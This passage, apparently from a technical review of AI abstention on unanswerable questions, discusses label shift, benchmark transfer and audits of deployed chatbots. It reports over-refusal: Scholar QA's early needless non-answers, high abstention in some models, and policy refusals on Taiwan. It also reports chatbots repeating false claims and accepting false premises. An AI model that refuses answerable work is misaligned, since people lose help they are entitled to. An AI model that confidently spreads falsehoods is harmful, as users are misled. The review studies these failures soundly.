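Real differences between types can be larger than in this example. Kirichenko and colleagues sort AbstentionBench's 20 datasets into six types: unknown answers, false premises, outdated answers, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The models they tested in 2025, including GPT-4o and o1, abstained almost perfectly on one dataset of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical questions. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) presents a method for improving abstention, but models using it still abstained correctly on only 17–42% of questions with missing context, compared with 64–72% of questions with unknown answers.

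A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of unanswerable question types, which mostly reflects the datasets available. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a selection from AbstentionBench in which thirteen subsets cover missing context and only one covers outdated answers. A product's users are unlikely to ask these types of questions in the same proportions.

Scores also depend on how the unanswerable questions are made. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared SQuAD 2.0's human-written unanswerable questions with two kinds made automatically, one by pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article and the other by swapping names, numbers or words in existing questions. The best score was 67.6 F1 with the human-written questions, 83.0 with the re-paired ones and 89.6 with the word swaps. The gap between human-written and re-paired questions was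 therefore 15.4 points, and for the two weaker systems it was 14.0 and 14.4. Half the test questions were answerable, so if scores on those were equal, a 15.4-point gap would mean a difference of about 31 points in the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable half.

In each case the researchers trained and tested the systems on the same kind of question. The result therefore shows that human-written unanswerable questions are harder to detect than generated ones, but not that training on one kind fails to transfer to the other. Even so, developers who test on generated questions may well overestimate how often their systems correctly abstain, and so underestimate the share of unanswerable queries in deployment.

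Questions that are unanswerable for the same reason can still differ in difficulty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tested retrieval systems on two sets of questions that the document collection could not fully answer. A developer would probably label both sets "missing from the documents". The first set came from an earlier method of generating questions. The second came from their own method, and its questions required combining facts from several passages, some of them from recent articles outside the collection. Among systems built on leading models such as GPT-5, the best gave acceptable responses to 67% of the first set and 28% of the second.

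### Changing the model

A new model can also change the rate of correct abstention, by different amounts for different types of unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

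The researchers also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. During fine-tuning, abstention generally improved on most types of unanswerable question, but it fell sharply on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of that type. If so, a developer has to consider each type's share of the training data as well as the total share of unanswerable questions.

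More recent models show the same patterns. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, and found that the reasoning versions still did worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on instructions for robots. On average, they abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less. A gap this large between two types of unanswerable query would badly distort an estimated base rate, although instructions to robots differ from users' questions.

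### Whether detection transfers

*SCENE* (Fu, Godbole and Jia, 2023) tested transfer directly by training a small language model on different unanswerable questions and evaluating it on SQuAD 2.0 and on ACE-whQA, a dataset from another source. ACE-whQA separates unanswerable questions whose passage contains a tempting wrong answer, such as another person's name for a "who" question, from those whose passage does not.

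| Unanswerable questions in training | Caught in SQuAD 2.0 | Caught in ACE-whQA, tempting answer | Caught in ACE-whQA, no tempting answer | Answerable ACE-whQA questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions paired with random passages | 3.4% | 46.3% | 76.3% | 69.1% |
| Questions paired with similar passages | 43.1% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 59.0% |
| Human-written (SQuAD 2.0) | 81.8% | 31.7% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
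| Human-written, plus SCENE's questions | 84.6% | 75.4% | 91.3% | 49.2% |

Training on human-written questions worked much better than training on either kind of pairing for SQuAD 2.0, but worse than both for ACE-whQA. The model trained on random pairings learned almost nothing about detecting SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, yet it caught more of ACE-whQA's than the model trained on human-written questions did. Unanswerable questions therefore don't fall on a single scale of difficulty where training on the hard ones also prepares a model for the easier ones. The reversal is too large to dismiss, although ACE-whQA has only about 250 questions of each kind and the 60.2% figure varied considerably between training runs.

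SCENE, Fu and colleagues' own method, replaces random words in answerable questions, filters out doubtful cases, and uses the model's predictions to label the rest. Adding its questions to the human-written ones raised the average F1 on ACE-whQA from 62.3 to 70.1, but the model also gave far fewer correct answers to answerable questions (last column). The average gives equal weight to answerable and unanswerable questions. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable, adding SCENE's questions would lower the score from about 77 to 58. They raise it only if more than about 37% of questions are unanswerable.

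*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) also reports poor transfer. After fine-tuning on questions about facts that change over time, small models abstained somewhat better on other subjects, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident.

Other studies had better results. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on a model's internal activity while it solved school maths problems. With the same threshold, the probe worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them. However, it predicts whether the model will solve a problem, so this doesn't show that a detector of missing context would recognise a false premise. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), an abstention score trained on one commonsense dataset had an AUROC of 0.93 on another. The decision rule and the quality of the answers didn't transfer, but in a case like that the developer only needs a new threshold.

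A new threshold is not enough if the ranking gets worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real accuracy-coverage curves with those of a perfect score. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the real curves fell further below the ideal. The changes included corrupted photographs and tissue images from a different hospital, so the evidence for language models is indirect. Rabanser and Papernot also point out that recalibration cannot improve the ranking if it preserves the scores' order. Label-shift correction with two classes preserves the order because it multiplies every question's odds by the same factor.

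### Checking before correcting

A developer can partly check the label shift assumption without any labels by estimating the base rate at two thresholds. If the assumption holds, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. Suppose a stricter threshold makes the system in the earlier example abstain on 80% of questions with missing context, 10% of those with false premises and 2% of answerable ones. It would then abstain on 73% of the unanswerable test questions and 7.8% of real traffic. Inverting these rates gives an estimated deployment base rate of 8.2%, compared with 11.7% at the ordinary threshold. With 1,000 test questions of each class and 10,000 logged queries, a gap of more than about two percentage points would be unlikely under label shift.

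If the estimates disagree, the developer should not use either. Even if they agree, both could be wrong, because a new type of unanswerable question might lower them equally. If the new questions get the same scores as answerable ones, the developer can't detect them from the logs.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several alarms on models that choose from a list of options. Each model received 200 familiar items, then 200 that came partly or entirely from a changed source. When all the later items came from the changed source, a test on the counts of predicted labels detected 95–99% of pure changes in class frequency, after about 36 items on average. A test for unfamiliar text detected almost none of these, but it detected 97–98% of changes in subject and of cases where a new class appeared. The label-count test also detected most of the subject changes and new classes,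 so an alarm from it alone does not show that label-shift correction is appropriate. The alarm is better evidence of a pure change in class frequency if the text test does not also go off.

This diagnosis is less clear for unanswerable questions. If they differ in wording or subject from answerable ones, a change in their number alone can set off the text test. A question can also become unanswerable while its text stays the same. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers. The text monitor flagged none of these items as unfamiliar, and the system still answered about 60% of them. The equivalent in a retrieval system is a familiar question whose supporting document has disappeared, so a monitor for such a system should include the retrieved text.

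A few labels are more informative than any of these alarms. In the two-type example, the developer expects the system to abstain on about 18 of 20 unanswerable questions, but in deployment it would abstain on about 11. To find 20 unanswerable questions, reviewers would have to label about 100 randomly chosen questions if 20% of those in deployment are unanswerable, or 400 if 5% are. They can also record why each one is unanswerable.

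### Treating each type as its own class

If the questions within each type stay the same, a change in the mix of types is ordinary label shift with more classes. The developer can then estimate separate rates for missing context and false premises, which in the example are 6% and 14% of all queries. Using both rates also changes the ranking, because it gives more weight to evidence of a false premise.

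A developer cannot estimate the separate rates of questions that lack context and questions with a false premise from the system's overall abstention rate alone. An abstention rate of 19.3% is consistent with 10.9% of deployment questions being unanswerable if all of those lack context, or 31% if all have a false premise. To narrow this range, the developer needs an output that distinguishes the types, such as Jain and colleagues' separate refusal token for each category.

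As with a single rate, an error in the measured needless abstention rate affects the estimates most where detection is poor, so they are least reliable for the types of question that the system most often misses. The developer also needs labelled examples of every type, and difficulty can still vary within a type, as Liu and colleagues' two sets of questions show.

### Types missing from the training data

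Users may also ask unanswerable questions of a type the developer has never seen. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) assume that questions in the known classes look the same in deployment as in training, but allow one new class to appear. Their motivating example is a diagnostic system in use when COVID-19 arrived. Ordinary label-shift methods fail here because they have to divide every case, including COVID-19 cases, among the known diseases.

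Garg and colleagues prove that it is possible to estimate the new class's share only if some inputs occur in known classes but never in the new one. For example, suppose that 30% of answerable questions in the test data are simple requests for a definition, and that no unanswerable question takes this form. If such requests make up 25.8% of traffic, then 25.8/30, or 86%, of all queries are answerable and the other 14% are of the new type. (With several known classes, the conditions are stricter. One that suffices is for each known class to have inputs that occur in no other class.)

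The PULSE method first estimates how the proportions of the known classes have changed and resamples the old data to match. It then trains a classifier to separate the resampled data from unlabelled new inputs, and uses the result to estimate the new class's share. On seven datasets, including text and medical images, PULSE was 10–25% more accurate than more general methods for handling new classes.

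Unanswerable questions may often fail the condition, because they can look just like answerable ones. If 10% of the new questions in the example also asked for a definition, definition requests would make up 27.2% of traffic, and the estimated share of the new type would fall from 14% to 9.3%. If 30% did, the estimate would be zero. Any overlap makes the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

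*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests another approach, which is to use the model's uncertainty to flag inputs that may belong to a new class. This only works if the model is less certain about inputs from a new class.

### A separate calibrator

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 with a set of questions, half of which came from another dataset. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the others. A single threshold on that probability therefore lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. They also trained a separate program to predict when the model's answers are wrong.

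Their calibrator uses the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on SQuAD questions and on a third dataset, different from the one in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56.1% of questions with the calibrator and 48.2% with the model's own probability. With a perfect ranking, it would have answered 74.9%. The calibrator helped more when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar test questions, and hardly at all when the whole test came from one source.

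All of these questions had answers in their passages, so the calibrator learned which ones were too hard for the model. It was much worse at recognising that a passage contained no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, it gave the right response to 54.0% of questions, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common class. Fu and colleagues got a similar result, 54.4%, with the best confidence threshold on a newer model. That threshold more than halved the number of answerable questions the model answered correctly. Conversely, training Kamath and colleagues' answering model on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions barely improved its ability to withhold wrong answers on the original test. This kind of calibrator may help when users' questions become harder or move to new subjects, but it is a poor safeguard against new types of unanswerable question.

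### What labelled batches can certify

A developer with enough labelled queries from the new traffic can choose a threshold without estimating a base rate. Saeed and colleagues do this by testing thresholds from strict to lenient until one fails. Their guarantee, much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, is that the error rate on queries from the same distribution as the labelled ones stays below the chosen maximum with 90% probability.

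To certify a maximum error rate of 10% this way, a developer needs at least 22 labelled answers that pass the threshold, all of them correct. A maximum of 5% requires at least 45, and a maximum of 1% requires at least 230. If some of the answers are wrong, the developer needs more.

A certified threshold carries no guarantee for kinds of input missing from the labelled batch. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for a maximum error rate of 10%, then tested them on nine changed sets of inputs, with three training runs each. Using a score that combined several signs of uncertainty, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 of 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in 3 of 27 for one with 4 billion. When the score was the highest option probability, the same procedure failed in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger, so certification does not make up for a poor score.

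Saeed and colleagues also retrained the two models on new sources and certified a separate threshold for each source with 160 labelled items. On requests to an assistant, half of which fell outside the listed options, the models answered 45% and 67% at error rates of about 4%. On banking requests, both models abstained on everything. On financial news, one model answered 5 of 400 items and got 2 wrong, and the other answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. These counts are small, but Saeed and colleagues conclude that certification on 160 items is fragile. If 5% of the questions put to a deployed question-answering product were unanswerable, a batch of 160 would contain only about eight of them, too few to represent several types.

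## Evidence from systems in use

To show that a base-rate mismatch has made a product too cautious, or not cautious enough, a developer would need to know the share of unanswerable queries in training and in deployment, and how often the product abstains on unanswerable and on answerable queries in real traffic. The best evidence would come from changing only the training share and measuring both abstention rates again on a labelled sample of real queries. Developers and auditors have published much weaker evidence, mostly overall abstention rates, which do not separate correct abstentions from needless ones. This evidence often covers only questions that researchers wrote or selected.

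### The Danish National Encyclopedia

The encyclopedia's question-answering system searches about 240,000 articles, and a language model writes an answer from the results. If the search returns nothing, the system defers, meaning it gives no answer. In addition to the 1,000 user queries mentioned earlier, which came from the system's logs, Hussain and Nielbo used 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from encyclopedia articles. They tested these questions in three wordings: the model's original chatty phrasing, short keywords and natural questions.

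| Search method | Users' queries with no source | Users' queries without mostly relevant sources | Generated queries with no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | 37.4% | 51.5% | 21–43% |
| By meaning and keywords | 27.8% | 43.1% | 21–38% |
| With related terms added by a language model | 22.1% | 36.7% | 15–22% |
| With a hypothetical answer written by a language model | 13.6% | 27.5% | 5–7% |

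The ranges in the last column cover the three wordings. Under the stricter standard in the column before it, a query counts as covered only if a language model judge rates its sources 4 or 5 out of 5 for relevance. With the most elaborate search, this standard doubles the share of users' queries without support, from 13.6% to 27.5%. Someone estimating the deployment rate for these 1,000 queries could therefore get anything from 14% to 52%, and would still not know whether the relevant sources contain the answer.

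Many of the queries are also hard to label as answerable or unanswerable. Only 21% are well-formed sentences, and a typical one is "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). The encyclopedia has plenty of material on that topic, but the query isn't a question with a correct answer.

A deferral does not prove that a question is unanswerable. Each generated query came from an article that contains its answer, so nearly all of them should be answerable. Yet the search by meaning and keywords found nothing for 21–38% of them, and almost all of those deferrals would be needless. The three sets contain the same questions in different wording, so the difference between 21% and 38% comes from the wording alone.

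Estimating the deployment rate by inverting the error rates, with the deferral rate on generated queries as the needless abstention rate, gives inconsistent results. Among the generated queries, the keywords are the closest match to what users type. With the search by meaning and keywords, the system defers on about 38% of these generated keywords but on only 27.8% of users' queries, which implies a negative deployment rate. With the hypothetical-answer search, the figures are about 5% and 13.6%, which imply a deployment rate of 9% if the system defers on every unanswerable query, or about 19% if it defers on half. The estimates from the two searches cannot both be right for the same users. The likely reason for the conflict is that users' answerable queries differ in kind from generated ones, which breaks the label-shift assumption.

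Hussain and Nielbo draw a different contrast, writing that generated queries suggest a need for a language model in over 90% of searches, against 27.8% for real queries. But 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the search by meaning and keywords finds nothing, and by that measure only 21–38% of the generated queries would need a language model. Much of the contrast seems to come from using different criteria. The bottom row of the table is a fairer comparison and matters more for abstention. It shows that, with the best search, the system would defer on users' queries at least twice as often as on generated ones.

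This case provides a deferral rate on real queries, but no training share of unanswerable queries, because the system defers by a fixed rule rather than a learned one. It also lacks the share of users' queries that were unanswerable, and separate deferral rates for answerable and unanswerable queries. The quality score doesn't reveal these figures, because it gives every deferral the lowest mark whether or not the encyclopedia had an answer.

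The developers can also change the deferral rate without retraining the model. Hussain and Nielbo propose trying the simpler search first and moving to the more elaborate ones only when it finds nothing. This would cut deferrals from 27.8% to at most 13.6% with the same users.

Four kinds of predictor did poorly at identifying, from a query's text alone, which search method it needed, because the right method depends on what the search index contains. A model fine-tuned to abstain based on the question alone would probably have the same difficulty here, whatever share of its training queries were unanswerable.

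Other deployed systems have a similar gap in their evidence. In *chATLAS*, Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that helps physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN search more than 30,000 documents. They used a benchmark of automatically generated question-answer pairs to guide its design. Such a benchmark can measure whether the search finds the right document, but not how often physicists ask about something the documents don't cover.

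### Needless non-answers in a scientific search tool

Developers sometimes describe over-refusal that they noticed and fixed. Ai2 Scholar QA is a free tool that writes reports on scientific questions from published papers. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers at first restricted the tool to quotations from the papers it had found. When those papers were not relevant enough, the tool discussed the quotations without answering the question.

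Singh and colleagues solved this by changing the instructions. The tool may now write a section from the model's memory if the search finds too little, and it labels that text accordingly. This made some unanswerable questions answerable, because the tool could now use more than the documents. The change did not require a new training mix, and it came before the developers' published results, so it is not a case of over-refusal discovered after release.

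The tool then received 30,200 questions in nine weeks. Users rated about 8% of the responses, and 85% of those ratings were positive. Singh and colleagues also sorted 383 neutral or negative comments into five groups, including requests for more detail, missing references and off-topic answers. None of the groups was for refusals, which suggests that the tool seldom annoys users by declining to answer. But the ratings and comments are weak evidence of how often it should decline, because a user who gets a confident answer to an unanswerable question may well give it a good rating.

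Meta's Llama 2 paper reports the share of refusal examples in its training data and the rate at which the model refuses needlessly. However, the refusal examples cover harmful requests rather than unanswerable queries, and the paper measures the rate on test prompts, not in deployment.

### Chatbots and false claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. It writes three prompts for each of ten claims: a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). The chatbot may debunk the claim, repeat it or decline to answer.

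NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares chatbot responses from August 2024 and August 2025. The share of prompts that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, and the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

| Audit | Declined | Repeated the claim | Debunked the claim | Share of given answers that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
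| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 11.5% | 28.5% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 35% |

Refusals were common in NewsGuard's early audits. Ten chatbots refused 144 of 570 prompts (25%) in a test on Russian disinformation, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

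The change from August 2024 to August 2025 looks like a move along a risk-coverage curve. Coverage rose from 69% to 100%, and the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%. If the chatbots handled everything else as before, the 31 percentage points of refusals would have become 14 points of debunks and 17 points of repeated falsehoods. More than half of the extra answers would then have been false, twice the rate among the answers the chatbots already gave. We would expect this if the chatbots had been declining the prompts they were most likely to get wrong.

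The summer of 2025 does not fit this pattern, however. NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) show that refusals and repeated falsehoods both fell between June and July. The next month, repeated falsehoods jumped by 15 points. NewsGuard chooses new claims from each month's news, and the claims are evidently harder in some months than in others. A comparison of two months a year apart may therefore depend heavily on which claims were chosen. The fall in refusals is better supported than the rise in false answers because it continued through all four audits.

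Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how much good or harm each outcome does. NewsGuard counts both refusals and repeated falsehoods as failures, and by that standard the chatbots improved, as their failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If a refusal is counted as neither good nor harmful, their behaviour in August 2025 was worse only if a repeated falsehood does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a debunk does good, which many people would say it does.

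By 2026 the results looked better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories spread by foreign states. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the story in about three quarters of 180 responses and failed to challenge it in 12. The 35% of August 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. But NPR used different questions and categories, so its figures cannot be added to the table. Nearly a fifth of the responses fit neither group, and some of these may be refusals.

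None of these audits reports the share of unanswerable queries in training or in deployment. They also do not measure correct abstention in the usual sense, because debunking the claim was always possible and better than declining. A chatbot that declines a malicious prompt may do so because of a safety rule rather than uncertainty about the facts.

### News questions from the public

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), used more ordinary questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 core questions came from audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters could add their own.

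The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the evaluated responses to core questions. If that rate holds for all the questions, and if every refusal was justified, the assistants declined fewer than 3% of the questions they could not answer accurately. This suggests that they refused too rarely, although a response with a significant error may still be more useful than none, and some of the 17 refusals may have been needless, since the journalists did not rate them.

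As refusal rates fell between the two rounds, the share of responses with a significant problem of any kind also fell, from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. Lowering the threshold for answering should by itself have made answers worse on average, so the assistants must also have improved in other ways, unless the questions had become easier.

The questions came from real people, but the researchers chose which ones to ask and told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The study therefore measures how often assistants refuse these selected questions, not how many of the public's news questions are unanswerable.

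### Other reasons why refusals fell

NewsGuard attributes the fall in refusals to web search. Chatbots that once said an event came after their training data ended can now look it up. This removes a good reason for declining and can greatly improve accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news in February 2026. With search, the chatbots answered 69–96% correctly. In a separate comparison to isolate the effect of search, accuracy was 89–97% with it and 51–61% without it.

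Each question had five options, so a chatbot that guesses when it cannot answer will be right a fifth of the time. After correcting for these lucky guesses, the chatbots in that comparison lacked the answers to roughly 49–61% of the questions without search and 4–14% with it. By the threshold formula, a chatbot should require about ten times stronger evidence before declining after a fall of that size. A chatbot given search but kept at the old threshold would have seriously over-refused news questions like these.

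That lower level of caution does not suit every kind of question. Suzgun and colleagues also altered details in their questions to give each one a subtle false premise. Models that had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, and the worst model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The model that caught the most false premises, 80%, came second in accuracy to one that caught only 59% but was better at finding the right source. Suzgun and colleagues point out that real users could easily make such mistakes by misremembering the news, but their constructed questions do not measure how often this happens.

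Search can also supply false claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. The claims were the same in both languages, so their number and subjects cannot explain the gap. NewsGuard, which ran the test, attributes it to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

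Company policy can also cause refusals. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) describes an audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. Part of the gap came from refusals to discuss Taiwan and other subjects. If a chatbot follows a rule to decline every question about Taiwan, correcting for base rates would not stop those refusals.

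Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce refusals. NewsGuard calls a chatbot that keeps declining questions about the news "an incomplete product". The BBC/EBU toolkit for developers lists "Refusal to answer legitimate news questions" among the errors to fix, although it also lists an over-confident tone. A company that responds to such criticism will lower its threshold for answering even if it thinks just as many questions are unanswerable as before.

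The audits' base rate also differs from that of ordinary traffic. Every NewsGuard prompt concerns a false claim, and Google objected to NPR's test that its questions were rare. As a rough calculation, suppose that one news question in 100 concerns a false claim, and that a chatbot could return to the earlier refusal rates of 3% on ordinary news questions (the first BBC study) and 31% on false claims (August 2024). Out of 1,000 questions, it would refuse about 25 more ordinary ones and repeat about two fewer falsehoods. If 20% of questions concerned false claims, it would refuse about 20 more ordinary ones and repeat 34 fewer falsehoods. The higher refusal rates would be hard to justify in the first case and easy to justify in the second, but which case is closer to real use cannot be determined from the audits.

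### Current models on the same questions

Benchmarks avoid one of these difficulties by giving every model the same questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, the multiple-choice test from October 2026 described earlier, covers models that people use now, though it is not evidence from real use. The table shows how five of its eight models responded to its 194 questions when the correct answer was among the four options, and how often they abstained after the researchers removed that answer. The shares of correct and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

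| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained when no option was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT Astra's 63% abstention rate looks less like over-refusal when the table compares it with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Astra gave 24 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Sol, but also 39 fewer wrong ones. Astra's policy is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. But the two models' thresholds for answering differ greatly, and if they serve similar users, for whom errors are similarly harmful, their abstention rates are very unlikely to both be right.

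Different abstention thresholds do not explain all the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained less often than Astra, yet it gave fewer correct answers and seven times as many wrong ones. It must contain less information about the subject or be worse at separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* is a limited guide to how models behave in use. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and the study used only one prompt, with abstention as a listed option. A model that readily picks "I abstain from answering" from a list may behave differently when someone asks it an open question in a chat.

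### How much a mismatch explains

We cannot confidently attribute any of these abstention rates to a mismatch between training and deployment. For the Danish encyclopedia, a fixed rule produces the deferrals, so we can rule out a mismatch as their cause. In Scholar QA, the instructions were the immediate cause, since changing them solved the problem. For the public chatbots, a mismatch is possible, but web search, company policy and the choice of test questions could each explain changes as large as those the auditors found. In the Arctic benchmark, all the models received the same questions, so the cause must lie in the models or their settings. Different shares of unanswerable questions in training could contribute, but so could different rewards for guessing.

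Base rates probably still matter in these products, though less directly. Adding search greatly reduced the share of news questions that a chatbot cannot answer, so the right amount of caution changed even if the training data stayed the same. The developers seem to have responded, because refusals became rare. Whether they went too far depends on how many of their users' questions rest on false claims or have no reliable source. The companies could estimate this by labelling a few hundred random queries from their logs.
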